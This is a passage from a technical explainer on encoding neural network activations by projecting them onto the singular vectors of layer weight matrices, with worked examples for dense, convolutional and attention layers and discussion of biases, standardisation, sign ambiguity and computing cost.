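# Compressing neural network activations by projecting them onto the singular vectors of layer weights

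## Weights, activations and the singular value decomposition

A neural network passes an input, such as an image or a passage of text, through a series of layers to produce an output. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the one it receives and passes it to the next layer. These lists are the network's activations, and a single input can produce tens of thousands of numbers at one layer. Researchers who want to know what a network does with a given image therefore need a way to shorten the lists without losing the important information.

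One method compresses a layer's input using the layer's own weights. Most layers multiply their input by a matrix of learned weights. The singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard tool of linear algebra, breaks any matrix into a set of directions, ordered from the one the matrix amplifies most to any that it cancels. An activation's coordinates along the first few directions form a short summary of what the layer does with it. The directions depend only on the weights, so finding them requires no data or labeled examples. Researchers have tried the method on image classifiers and language models. *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa et al., 2026) applies it to a network that checks spacecraft data for faults.

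### What a layer computes

The simplest kind of layer is a dense layer, in which every neuron receives every number in the incoming activation x. Each neuron has one weight for each of these numbers. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products (a dot product), then adds a constant, its bias, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function f. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If the neurons' weights are the rows of a matrix W and their biases form a vector b, the layer's output is f(Wx + b).

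Without the nonlinear function f, a stack of layers could compute only what a single linear layer can, because multiplying by several matrices in a row is the same as multiplying once by their product. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) point this out in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

The SVD applies only to the weight matrix W. Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, use "linear layer" to mean the linear map alone, without bias or nonlinearity. Capelli and colleagues attach the bias to W as an extra column before decomposing it, which changes the resulting singular vectors. Both approaches leave the nonlinearity out of the decomposition. "Activation" can mean either the vector that enters a layer or the one that leaves it. Here it means the vector that enters, unless otherwise noted, because W multiplies that vector.

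VGG16, a much-studied image classifier with 13 convolutional and 3 dense layers, illustrates how large activations and we
ight matrices can be. According to the layer table in *Scaling up ridge regression for brain encoding* (2024), its convolutional part outputs a 7 × 7 grid with 512 numbers at each position, which flattens into a list of 25,088. The first dense layer turns that list into 4,096 numbers using 102,764,544 weights and biases, nearly three quarters of the network's parameters.

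The 25,088 numbers are unlabelled, and reading them one at a time misses patterns that span many neurons. For the latter reason, Meller and Berkouk (2023), in *Singular Value Representation*, argue for studying directions instead of single neurons. Treating the whole list as a point in space is also a problem. Manovi (2026), in *Theory and Applications of Pervasive Signal Processing*, describes how a point's nearest and farthest neighbours end up at almost the same distance as the number of dimensions grows, so asking which earlier images an activation resembles becomes less informative. It is also hard to estimate how the numbers vary together, because their covariance matrix has about 315 million distinct entries and the image sets on which Manovi fits her models have 40,000 training images each.

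These figures make the problem look worse than it is. Trained layers tend to concentrate variation along comparatively few directions, as Manovi also argues, so a short description may be possible if those directions can be found.

### Splitting the matrix into components

The SVD writes the weight matrix as a product of three others:

W = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are the right singular vectors. Each is a direction in the layer's input: a list as long as x, of length one when measured as an arrow, and perpendicular to all the other columns. The columns of U, the left singular vectors, are directions of the same kind in the layer's output. Σ is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, which holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, none of them negative. Every matrix of real numbers has such a factorisation, whatever its shape. Multiplying out the three factors turns the layer's matrix product into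 a sum:

Wx = Σᵢ σᵢ (vᵢ · x) uᵢ

The large Σ here means "add up over i". Each term comes from one component, which is a singular value σᵢ with its right singular vector vᵢ and left singular vector uᵢ. The dot product of x with vᵢ measures how far x extends along vᵢ. The component's share of the output is uᵢ multiplied by this dot product and by σᵢ.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, say that any piece of a matrix with this form reads along v and writes along u. A component "reads" v in the sense that its contribution depends on x only through vᵢ · x. The roles of u and v vary between papers. In *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), a study of the image-and-text model CLIP, an attention head reads from the left singular vectors and writes to the right ones. The roles swap whenever the activation is a row vector that multiplies the matrix from the left.

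Each singular value is the factor by which W stretches the corresponding right singular vector. W maps the sphere of inputs of length one to an ellipsoid whose half-axes have lengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on. Of these inputs, v₁ produces the longest output, which has length σ₁.

Because the right singular vectors are perpendicular, adding any multiple of v₁ to x changes only the coordinate along v₁. The left singular vectors are also perpendicular, so no component can cancel or duplicate what another adds to the output. The squared length of the output is therefore the sum of σᵢ²(vᵢ · x)² over the components, and each term is that component's contribution. The rows of W, one for each neuron, are usually not perpendicular. Two neurons with similar rows respond to similar inputs, so their outputs partly repeat each other.

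An encoding is the list of an activation's coordinates along the first κ right singular vectors, where the user chooses κ, the retained rank. Capelli and Manovi's group at the University of Bologna calls its version a corevector and computes it from weights and biases together.

The decomposition is not quite unique. Flipping the signs of both vᵢ and uᵢ leaves their product unchanged, so the sign of a coordinate is a convention. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) calls singular vectors "intrinsically unoriented" and takes absolute values in one experiment and treats the two ends of each vector as separate features in another. When two singular values are equal, any perpendicular pair of directions in the plane of their right singular vectors works equally well, provided the left vectors are rotated to match. When two values are close but not equal,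 a small change in the weights can thoroughly mix their vectors.

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) give a toy example of what a component might mean. They decompose a small table that links four items (a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose) to properties such as "can fly" and "has petals". One input direction has positive entries for the two animals and negative entries for the two plants. The corresponding output direction has a positive entry for "can move", and the pair's singular value is larger than those for the finer distinctions between bird and fish or flower and tree. This example is unusually easy to interpret because every input and output already has a name, unlike the entries of a singular vector from the middle of VGG16.

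### A worked example

This example uses a layer with three inputs and two neurons, without the bias and the nonlinearity. The rows of W are (2, 2, 0) and (1, −1, 0), and the activation is x = (3, 1, 5). Direct multiplication gives 2·3 + 2·1 + 0·5 = 8 for the first neuron and 1·3 − 1·1 + 0·5 = 2 for the second, so the output is (8, 2).

These two rows happen to be perpendicular, so the SVD is easy to find by hand. The singular values are the lengths of the rows, √8 ≈ 2.83 and √2 ≈ 1.41, and the right singular vectors are the rows divided by their lengths.

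| Component | σ | v | u | Coordinate v · x | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.83 | (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (1, 0) | 2.83 | (8, 0) |
| 2 | 1.41 | (0.71, −0.71, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 | (0, 2) |

The full encoding of x is (2.83, 1.41). These coordinates happen to equal the singular values for this x, but the activation (1, 3, 5) has coordinates 2.83 and −1.41 and produces the output (8, −2). The first coordinate is proportional to the sum of the first two inputs, and the second to their difference. Each left singular vector corresponds to a single neuron here because the rows are perpendicular. In a trained layer, it would normally combine many neurons.

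The third input has no effect on the output. If the 5 were 500, the layer would still produce (8, 2). Yet the third input contributes 25 of the 35 units in the squared length of x. The two-number encoding therefore discards most of the activation's squared length without changing the layer's output. Principal component analysis, which picks directions by how much the activations vary, might well have put the third input first.

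VGG16's first dense layer has the same feature on a much larger scale. It has 4,096 outputs, so its matrix has at most 4,096 non-zero singular values. At least 20,992 of the 25,088 dimensions of its input therefore do not affect its output.

Shortening the toy encoding to one number, by keeping only the first component, gives the output (8, 0) instead of (8, 2). The squared error is 4 out of a total squared length of 68, or about 6%. A classical theorem guarantees that no other matrix with a single component is closer to W overall, but the guarantee does not apply to each input separately. For the input (3, −3, 5), the true output is (0, 6), but the coordinate along v₁ is zero, so the one-number encoding is zero and the shortened layer returns (0, 0).

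### Origins of the method, and what a user has to settle

Saxe and colleagues' 2013 paper is an early landmark, although they decomposed a matrix of correlations between a training set's inputs and outputs rather than layer weights. They wanted to work out how a network without nonlinearities learns. Praggastis and colleagues built on that work in 2022. They defined an SVD for the weights of convolutional layers and projected activations onto the singular vectors. In the same year, Millidge and Black related singular vectors to vocabulary in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) cites them and describes the decomposition of transformer weights as an active line of work. In *SVD-based Peephole and Clustering to Enhance Trustworthiness in DNN Classifiers* (2024), Manovi, Capelli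 and colleagues combined the projection with clustering and named the projected vector a peephole. The group later renamed it the corevector and kept "peephole" for the labelled description they build from the clusters.

Building such an encoding for a real network involves more choices than the toy layer suggests, because a convolutional layer or an attention head offers more than one candidate matrix, and κ must also be chosen. A direction that the matrix amplifies strongly need not match any concept with a name. The full SVD reproduces W exactly, but a nonlinearity and more layers follow W, so a direction that W barely amplifies may still determine the network's output. Manovi acknowledges that a layer's dominant singular directions need not be the ones that matter most to the function that the whole network computes.

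## Computing the encoding for a dense layer

The University of Bologna group computes corevectors from a network that has already finished training, and leaves its weights as they are. For a dense layer with n inputs and m neurons, Capelli and colleagues and Manovi give the same procedure:

1. Attach the bias vector b to the weight matrix W as an extra column. The result, A = [W | b], has m rows and n + 1 columns.
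2. Compute the SVD of this larger matrix, A = PΣQᵀ. P holds the left singular vectors and Q the right ones, the roles that U and V played above. The letter v now stands for the encoding.
3. Keep the first κ columns of Q and call them Q′.
4. For each new input, append a 1 to the activation x and compute v = Q′ᵀ[x; 1].

The first three steps happen once per layer, and only the last one repeats. The appended 1 multiplies the column of biases, so A[x; 1] equals Wx + b. This technique is common, and *Catch-Only-One* (2025) absorbs biases into weight matrices in the same way. Each entry vᵢ of the corevector is the dot product of [x; 1] with one right singular vector qᵢ.

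Manovi keeps 50 components for VGG16's first dense layer, which reduces 25,088 numbers to 50. Capelli and colleagues also keep 50, for the layer of their spacecraft network that outputs 256 numbers.

Capelli and colleagues introduce v as a "reduced-dimensional representation of y", where y = Wx + b is the layer's output before the nonlinearity. But the formula for v contains x and not y, so the corevector encodes the layer's input. The two descriptions are closely related. For any component with a non-zero singular value, the SVD implies

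vᵢ = qᵢ · [x; 1] = (pᵢ · y) / σᵢ

Dividing the output's coordinate along the left singular vector pᵢ by σᵢ therefore gives the same number. The encoding uses the vector that enters the decomposed layer, but one formula in Manovi's thesis has the index of the preceding layer's input, which generally has the wrong length. A later formula, in the analysis of computational requirements, has the right index.

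### What the encoding preserves

If κ is large enough to include every component with a non-zero singular value, the encoding determines the layer's output exactly:

y = Σᵢ σᵢvᵢpᵢ

Applying the nonlinearity to y gives the activation that the next layer receives. Keeping only the first κ components omits the later terms from y, and the squared error in y is the sum of σᵢ²vᵢ² over the omitted terms.

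VGG16's first dense layer has 4,096 outputs, so a lossless encoding needs at most 4,096 numbers, about a sixth of the length of the input. Reducing the encoding from 4,096 numbers to 50 can lose information about the layer's output.

The 20,992 or more input dimensions that do not affect the output make up the null space of W. *Catch-Only-One* writes this as W(x + δ) = Wx for any δ in the null space. (A has one more column than W, but the appended input entry is always 1, so it adds no dimension in which the input can vary.) *Understanding Neural Network Systems for Image Analysis using Vector Spaces* (2024) calls the null space the "rejected signal space" and the rest of the input space the "signal space".

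Every layer with more inputs than outputs has a null space of this kind. As *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020) points out, if two inputs to the layer differ only by a vector in the null space, the network's output is the same for both. This holds as long as no other connection carries x around the layer, and VGG16 has none.

So a lossless encoding recovers the layer's output but usually not x itself. This doesn't matter for describing what the layer computes, but it can matter for spotting unusual inputs, because an activation may be abnormal mainly in its null-space part, which corevectors omit. *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis* uses this part by training a network so that the training data project strongly into the null spaces of the layers.

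Truncation also discards information that can affect the layer's output. A 50-number corevector stays the same when x moves along any of at least 25,038 dimensions, and up to 4,046 of those change the output.

### Including the bias

The two-neuron layer from the worked example shows how much the bias column can matter. Its weight rows were (2, 2, 0) and (1, −1, 0), and the activation was x = (3, 1, 5). With biases b = (0, 4), the output becomes (8, 6), and the rows of A are (2, 2, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 4). These rows are still perpendicular, so their lengths are again the singular values.

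| Component | σ | q | p | Coordinate q · [x; 1] | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.24 | (0.24, −0.24, 0, 0.94) | (0, 1) | 1.41 | (0, 6) |
| 2 | 2.83 | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 2.83 | (8, 0) |

The difference between the first two inputs used to belong to the weaker component, with a singular value of 1.41, but now belongs to the stronger one. An encoding with κ = 1 therefore yields the output (0, 6) and loses the larger number, 8, giving a squared error of 64 out of 100. Decomposing W alone, keeping one component and adding b afterwards would give (8, 4), with a squared error of 4.

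This does not contradict the theorem that the truncated SVD is the closest matrix of its rank. In the theorem, the last column of A counts like any other, as if the number it multiplies could vary as freely as the rest of the activation, but that number is always 1. In the example, 0.94 of the first coordinate's 1.41 comes from the bias and is the same for every input.

The left singular vectors of A are the eigenvectors of AAᵀ, which equals WWᵀ + bbᵀ. A bias vector that is large compared with the weights can therefore almost entirely determine the leading singular vector. The coordinate along that vector will then be nearly constant across inputs.

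The size of this effect also depends on the constant appended to the input, which is a convention. Appending 2 instead of 1 and halving the biases leaves the layer's output unchanged, but the second row of A becomes (1, −1, 0, 2), with length 2.45. The sum of the inputs, at 2.83, then ranks first again. As the appended constant grows, the result approaches the SVD of W alone.

Capelli and colleagues include the biases so that the encoding preserves the role of all the neurons' parameters. v then determines y without any further addition. Manovi notes that one can study the singular values of either W or A. W is the more natural choice for studying how the layer treats differences between inputs, since a bias shifts a neuron's output by the same amount for every input. With A, it is worth checking whether the last entry of any leading qᵢ is close to 1 or −1, which indicates a nearly constant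 coordinate.

### Scaling and standardising

The corevector leaves each coordinate unscaled. Praggastis and colleagues instead multiply each coordinate by its singular value and call the product, σᵢ(vᵢ · x), the "signal" of the activation along vᵢ. Both versions contain the same information, but they give different similarities between activations.

If the decomposition of W keeps all non-zero components, the distance between two scaled encodings equals the distance between the layer's outputs for those inputs, before the nonlinearity. Without scaling, it equals the distance between the inputs after their null-space parts are removed. Scaling is therefore useful when two activations should count as similar if the layer maps them to similar outputs. Otherwise, a large difference along a direction with a small singular value can outweigh a small difference along one with a large singular value,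 even when the second difference changes the output more.

This choice makes no difference in the Bologna group's pipeline, because both Capelli and colleagues and Manovi standardise each coordinate of the corevectors before clustering them. They subtract the coordinate's mean μᵢ over a set of examples and divide by its standard deviation sᵢ.

zᵢ = (vᵢ − μᵢ) / sᵢ

Multiplying vᵢ by σᵢ also multiplies μᵢ and sᵢ by σᵢ, so the factor cancels. After this step, the singular values no longer affect any distance and only determine which κ directions enter the encoding.

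Subtracting the mean also removes the constant that the bias adds to each coordinate. In the two-neuron example, A and W give the same two standardised coordinates, one for the sum of the first two inputs and one for their difference. Only the order differs, which determines which coordinate is kept when κ = 1. In a trained layer, the bias normally changes the directions as well as their order.

A drawback of standardising is that a coordinate that hardly varies, or that barely influences the output, gets the same spread as the leading one. Standardising also requires data, because μᵢ and sᵢ come from activations, whereas the directions come from the weights alone. A different set of examples would therefore give different values of μᵢ and sᵢ.

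How much this matters depends on the clustering method. K-means, one of the methods that Manovi tests, assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre by ordinary distance, so it gives every standardised coordinate equal weight. A Gaussian mixture, which Capelli and colleagues use, models each cluster as a bell-shaped cloud with its own covariance matrix. It measures distance relative to the cloud's spread in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance), which doesn't change when a coordinate is rescaled.

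### Signs and near-equal singular values

Flipping the arbitrary sign of a coordinate mirrors the encodings but preserves all distances between them, so the same encodings still cluster together. However, if someone recomputes the SVD and the software returns a different sign, the stored cluster centres will no longer match new encodings. A monitoring system should therefore save Q′ along with the centres.

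Signs matter more when a rule treats positive and negative coordinates differently. Praggastis and colleagues interpret a positive signal as a positive correlation with the singular vector, and count a component as significant for an image only when the signal exceeds a threshold. They also considered negative correlations but found the positive ones more informative. Flipping the signs of both singular vectors in a component would swap the images with positive signals and those with negative signals, so such a rule needs either a fixed sign convention or a check of both positive and negative signals.

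A less obvious problem is that when singular values are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can rotate the singular vectors and change the encoding substantially. Consider two versions of a small layer without biases. The first has rows (2.01, 2, 0) and (2.01, −2, 0), and the second has rows (2.01, 2.01, 0) and (2, −2, 0). No weight differs by more than 0.01, and both matrices have singular values 2.843 and 2.828. But the first matrix has right singular vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), while those of the second are rotated by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, −0.71, 0). The activation (3, 1, 5) is therefore encoded as (3, 1) with the first matrix and (2.83, 1.41) with the second.

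The plane that the two directions span stays fixed. In both versions it contains the first two inputs and excludes the third, and both encodings have a squared length of 10. Praggastis and colleagues assume that no non-zero singular values repeat, which they say holds in practice. Exact ties may well be rare in trained networks, but the example needs only two nearly equal singular values. The possible rotation generally grows with the size of the change in the weights divided by the gap between the singular values.

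A description of one component can therefore stop being accurate after a little more training, even if the layer behaves almost exactly as before. Describing components with similar singular values as a group is safer, provided a clear gap separates the group's singular values from the others. If the cut-off κ falls inside such a group, even the retained subspace is unstable.

Standardising makes this worse, because rotating the directions within the retained subspace can change distances between standardised corevectors, though not between raw ones. Suppose that two coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 4 and 1. Standardising makes their elongated cloud round. If the SVD had returned directions turned by 45 degrees, both coordinates would have a variance of 2.5 and their correlation would be 0.6. The cloud would then stay elongated after standardising, and K-means could find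 different clusters in the same activations. A Gaussian mixture with full covariance matrices can in principle account for the rotation, but in practice its result can still depend on where fitting starts.

### Computing cost

The decomposition is the step that takes the most computation. Manovi states that the number of operations grows with the smaller of mn² and nm². For VGG16's first dense layer, the smaller is nm², about 420 billion, multiplied by a constant that depends on the algorithm. The decomposition runs once for each trained network. A user who needs only 50 components can use an iterative algorithm that finds the leading ones without computing the rest.

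Projecting each new input then takes about κn multiplications. With κ = 50 that is 1.25 million for this layer, which adds about 1.2% to the 103 million that the layer itself performs. The network has already computed x, and the projection needs no gradients or second pass. Q′ contains 1.25 million numbers, which take up about 5 megabytes at four bytes each.

Manovi measured the extra time needed to compute a complete reliability score, which covers several layers and includes the comparison with the clusters. On an Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor, the extra time averaged 2.6 milliseconds per image for VGG16 and 1.5 milliseconds for ViT-B16, a transformer-based image classifier. The H100 is far more powerful than a satellite's computer, so these timings do not show whether the method is fast enough on board.

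Dense layers account for very little of the arithmetic. With the layer sizes and ranks that Manovi lists for VGG16, the formula κn gives fewer than 2 million multiplications for the three dense layers together and more than 2 billion for the ten listed convolutional layers.

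## Convolutional and transformer layers: which matrix to decompose

The figure of more than 2 billion multiplications for VGG16's convolutional layers comes from treating each layer as a single matrix that acts on the whole image. A much smaller matrix can represent the same convolution, but its singular vectors mean something different. Transformers involve a similar choice, because an attention head's four weight matrices affect its output only in pairs.

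### Two matrices for one convolution

A convolutional layer applies the same d filters at every position of an image. Its input is a grid with c numbers, called channels, at each position. Each filter has one weight for each channel at each position in a k × k window, and its output is the dot product of those weights with the patch of input under the window. The layer's weights therefore form a four-dimensional d × c × k × k array, which has to be turned into a matrix before the SVD applies.

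One option is to flatten each filter into a row of ck² weights, which gives a d × ck² matrix. Multiplying this matrix by an input patch, flattened into a column of the same length, gives the layer's d outputs at that position. VGG16's second convolutional layer has 64 filters, each covering 64 channels in a 3 × 3 window, so its matrix is 64 × 576.

The other option is the Toeplitz form, a matrix that acts on the whole image at once, with one column for every number in the input and one row for every number in the output. Each row holds one filter at one position, with the filter's weights in the columns that the window covers and zeros elsewhere. The same VGG16 layer has 224 × 224 × 64 outputs, so its Toeplitz matrix has 3.21 million rows, each with at most 576 non-zero entries.

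Both matrices produce the same outputs, but their SVDs differ. For example, suppose a layer applies two filters of width two, with weights (2, 2) and (1, −1), to a strip of four pixels with one channel. The flattened matrix is 2 × 2. Its singular values are 2.83 and 1.41, and its right singular vectors are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which correspond to the sum and difference of two neighbouring pixels. The Toeplitz matrix is 6 × 4, because each filter fits in three places. Its singular values are 3.74, 3.03, 2.00 and 1.68, and its leading right singular vector is (0.22, 0.67, 0.67, 0.22). This vector spans the whole strip and has more weight in the middle, because two windows cover each middle pixel and only one covers each end.

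The two decompositions respond differently when the image's content moves. If the strip changes from (1, 5, 5, 1) to (5, 5, 1, 1), the bright pair moves one pixel to the left. The leading Toeplitz coordinate falls from 7.16 to 5.37. The flattened form has one coordinate per window along (0.71, 0.71), and these change from 4.24, 7.07 and 4.24 to 7.07, 4.24 and 1.41. The peak stays at 7.07 but moves with the bright pair.

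The flattened form is therefore better for studying which local patterns a layer responds to, wherever they occur. The Toeplitz form is better for bounding how much a layer can amplify a small change to an image, because its singular values are the factors by which the layer stretches the whole input. The flattened matrix's largest singular value, 2.83, is too low to serve as this bound, because overlapping windows use the same pixel more than once. The Toeplitz singular vectors also depend on the size of the image, even when the filters stay the same.

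### Comparing the two forms on trained networks

Praggastis and colleagues chose the flattened form, partly because the dot products between its rows compare the filters with one another, just as those between the rows of a dense layer's matrix compare neurons. The Toeplitz matrix repeats these dot products for every position and adds others between filters at different, partly overlapping positions. They consider the meaning of the added products unclear.

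They also tested the choice against earlier work by Martin and Mahoney, who studied the squared singular values of dense layers. In well-trained networks these tend to have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most values are small, a few are very large, and the frequency falls off roughly as a power of the size. Martin and Mahoney associate a smaller exponent, α, in this power law with stronger regularisation. The score for a whole network is the sum, over its layers, of α times the logarithm of the largest squared singular value. Lower scores predict better test accuracy, and computing them requires no test data.

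If a matrix form captures what a convolutional layer has learned, its spectrum should behave the same way. For VGG16's first layer, the flattened matrix has a heavy-tailed spectrum, but the Toeplitz matrix does not. For the second layer, the flattened matrix has 64 singular values and an α of 1.66, while the Toeplitz matrix has 3.21 million singular values and an α of 4.63.

The flattened form has the lower α in layers 2 to 6, and the Toeplitz form in layers 7 to 13. In layer 13, α is 1.75 for the Toeplitz form and 4.02 for the flattened form. Some of the Toeplitz figures are hard to reconcile with VGG16's usual dimensions. For example, Praggastis and colleagues list 1.61 million singular values for layer 13, which has only 100,352 outputs when the network receives its standard 224 × 224 image.

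Comparing whole networks gives stronger evidence. Praggastis and colleagues computed the score for models of varying depth from the ResNeXt, FD-MobileNet and MeNet families of image classifiers. The flattened version predicted test accuracy considerably better than the Toeplitz version. It also did better than the matrices in the earlier work, which were the small k × k slices of each filter.

This is a good reason to think that the flattened matrix's singular values reflect the quality of training. It is weaker evidence about the singular vectors, since a spectrum can predict accuracy even if no single direction has a recognisable meaning. Praggastis and colleagues present the inference from heavy tails to meaningful directions as an intuition.

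### One signal per patch

With the flattened form, each component produces a coordinate for every patch. Praggastis and colleagues scale this coordinate by the singular value, which gives the signal σᵢ(vᵢ · p) for patch p. The first layer of their small handwritten-digit network has 32 filters of 3 × 3 pixels on a single channel, so the flattened matrix is 32 × 9 and has nine components. The image has 676 patches, so each component yields a 26 × 26 map of signals.

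An ordinary convolution can compute these maps by using the right singular vectors as filters, since each vector has as many entries as a filter. But the result may not be much shorter than the activation. VGG16's last convolutional layer, Conv5_3, receives 100,352 numbers arranged in a 14 × 14 grid. Keeping 377 components, the number that Manovi uses for this layer, at each grid position would give 73,892 numbers.

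Praggastis and colleagues therefore average each component's signal over all the patches, which leaves one number per component. They acknowledge that this summary is coarse, because it doesn't show how concentrated a signal is. In a 14 × 14 map, a signal of 196 at one position and zero elsewhere has the same average as a signal of 1 everywhere.

Positive and negative signals can also cancel when averaged. On the strip (1, 5, 5, 1), the component that measures differences has signals of −4, 0 and 4, which average to zero. A uniform strip, which has no edges, has the same average.

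The same cancellation occurs on almost any large image. The signal is linear in the patch, so the average signal equals the signal of the average patch. As the window slides one pixel at a time, nearly every pixel occupies every position in the window, so the entries of the average patch are almost equal within each channel. The average signal therefore depends mainly on each channel's mean level. If a component's weights sum to zero within each channel, as an edge detector's typically do, its signal averages to roughly zero.

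Praggastis and colleagues find that strong average signals can still separate classes, which is plausible in deeper layers, where a channel's mean may itself be informative. For early layers, they look at the maps directly. Taking the largest signal in each map would also give one number per component, and it would preserve a strong local response but not how much of the map it covers.

### Which form the Bologna group uses

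Capelli and colleagues note that their formula for a dense layer also covers convolutions. Their spacecraft network has two convolutional layers, with 38 and 76 filters, but they encode only the dense layer that follows, so they do not have to choose between the two matrix forms.

Manovi also encodes convolutional layers, and her thesis describes both the Toeplitz and flattened forms. The theoretical part writes a convolution as a Toeplitz matrix but notes that people seldom construct this matrix explicitly. An appendix gives Conv5_3 an equivalent weight matrix of 4,608 × 512, which is the transpose of the flattened form (512 channels × 9 window positions = 4,608). But her table of layer sizes lists an input of 100,352 numbers for the same layer, which is the whole 14 × 14 × 512 activation, as the Toeplitz form requires.

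Manovi's choices of κ also suggest that she used the Toeplitz form. She keeps 500 components for the layer Conv1_2, which has only 64 filters, so its flattened matrix has at most 64 non-zero singular values. She keeps between 442 and 496 for three other layers, which have 128 or 256 filters. She could have included right singular vectors from the null space, but there would be little reason to. The flattened form would also produce 196 corevectors per image at Conv5_3, whereas her method clusters one per layer, so the Toeplitz form is more likely.

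If each retained singular vector is as long as the layer's entire input, the ten convolutional layers need about 2.3 billion stored numbers with Manovi's sizes and ranks. That is roughly 9 gigabytes at four bytes each, for a network with about 138 million parameters. Manovi describes the configuration as a deliberately demanding upper bound and suggests using fewer layers or selected filters.

For Conv5_3 alone, the flattened form would cut storage from 37.8 million numbers to 1.7 million. But it would raise multiplications from 37.8 million to about 340 million, because the projection has to run on all 196 patches. Averaging the patches first would avoid most of that increase, but would cause the losses just described.

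### The two matrices of an MLP

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image, and keeps a vector for each one, called the residual stream. Each block reads this vector and adds its result back to it. A block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately.

The MLP computes W_out f(W_in x + b_in) + b_out. In ViT-B16, W_in expands each token from 768 numbers to 3,072, and W_out reduces them back to 768. The nonlinearity f between the two matrices prevents multiplying them into one, so each needs its own SVD.

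The right singular vectors of W_in are directions in the MLP's 768-dimensional input. The left singular vectors of W_out are directions that the MLP writes to the residual stream. The other two sets of singular vectors lie in the 3,072-dimensional hidden layer but do not align with each other. Because the activation function f acts on each hidden neuron separately, a single component of W_in usually affects many components of W_out, so there is no fixed pairing between input and output directions.

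The shapes of the matrices also affect how much of the input an encoding can capture. If W_in has the maximum of 768 non-zero singular values, a complete encoding determines its entire input, whereas W_out has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions. For ViT-B16, Manovi encodes the inputs to both MLP matrices in all 12 blocks, as well as the input to the final classification layer.

### Attention heads: what to copy

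An attention layer consists of several parallel heads. For each token, a head computes a weighted average over the tokens it can attend to, and adds a transformed version of that average to the token's residual stream. Each head has four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O (query, key, value and output). W_Q and W_K determine the attention weights, and W_V and W_O determine how the average is transformed.

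Decomposing these matrices one at a time makes little sense. Doubling every entry of W_V and halving every entry of W_O changes the singular values of both but leaves the head's output unchanged. More generally, replacing W_V with MW_V and W_O with W_O M⁻¹, for any invertible matrix M, also leaves the output unchanged but can change the singular vectors too. The product W_O W_V, called the OV matrix, stays the same in both cases. The corresponding product for queries and keys, W_Qᵀ W_K, is called the QK matrix.

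*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* reports that residual stream vectors in GPT2-small have 768 dimensions, while each head works internally with 64. Both products are therefore 768 × 768 matrices with at most 64 non-zero singular values, so 64 coordinates are enough for a lossless encoding.

If aⱼ is the attention weight on source token j, and xⱼ is that token's activation, the head adds

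Σⱼ aⱼ Σᵢ σᵢ (vᵢ · xⱼ) uᵢ

Each component projects the source token onto vᵢ and writes the result along uᵢ. Both are directions in the residual stream, so the directions one head writes can be compared directly with those a later head reads. *From Weights to Concepts* uses this property to interpret heads in CLIP's image encoder, where each head also has up to 64 components.

The coordinates vᵢ · xⱼ describe what the head could copy from source token j. How much it copies also depends on the attention weight aⱼ, so a token with a large coordinate but an attention weight near zero contributes almost nothing. To describe what passes through the head, one can project the weighted average Σⱼ aⱼxⱼ instead. *From Weights to Concepts* makes a similar point, that the effect of a writing direction depends on both the input and the attention scores.

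### Attention heads: where to look

The QK matrix differs from every other matrix here because it acts on two activations and produces a single number. For a receiving token x and a source token y, the attention score is

xᵀ W_QK y = Σᵢ σᵢ (x · uᵢ)(vᵢ · y)

up to a fixed division by the square root of the head's size, which is 8 for GPT2-small. The head then applies the softmax function, which converts the scores for all the source tokens into positive weights that sum to 1.

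Both uᵢ and vᵢ are input directions in this case. When x has a large coordinate along uᵢ and y has a large coordinate along vᵢ, the component raises the score if the signs match and lowers it if they differ. If either coordinate is zero, the component contributes nothing.

Suppose a head has one component, with σ = 2, u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), and the tokens are x = (3, 1) and y = (2, 4). The score is 2 · 3 · 4 = 24 when x receives information from y, and 2 · 2 · 1 = 4 when y receives it from x. We therefore have to encode each token twice, along the u directions as a receiver and along the v directions as a source.

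Many newer language models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions. The rotation comes between W_Qᵀ and W_K, so the QK matrix changes with the distance between the two tokens. An SVD of W_QᵀW_K applies only when that distance is zero. Rotary embeddings don't affect the OV matrix.

### Folding in biases

*Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) adds the biases to all of these matrices, as an extra row instead of a column because it treats activations as row vectors. This lets it apply the same SVD to attention heads and MLPs, then test which components a language model needs for a task. The two MLP matrices work exactly like dense layers.

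For the OV matrix, the value bias adds the same vector to the head's output for every input, because the attention weights sum to 1. The output bias b_O belongs to the whole attention layer, and Ahmad and colleagues divide it equally among the heads. Any division that sums to b_O gives the same total, but different divisions give the heads different singular vectors.

The QK matrix needs an extra row and an extra column, because there are two activations. Multiplying out the score with its biases gives four terms:

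xᵀW_QᵀW_K y + xᵀW_Qᵀb_K + b_QᵀW_K y + b_Qᵀb_K

The two terms that contain the key bias b_K do not depend on the source token y, so they add the same amount to all of a receiving token's scores. Adding a constant to every score does not change the softmax output, so the key bias has no effect on the attention weights. However, a large key bias can still dominate the leading component, as in a dense layer. Setting b_K to zero before the decomposition avoids this.

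### Folding in normalisation

Most transformers normalise a token's vector before each attention layer and each MLP. In layer normalisation, the network subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, which gives x̃. It then multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. With the gains in a vector g and the offsets in a vector β, the next matrix computes

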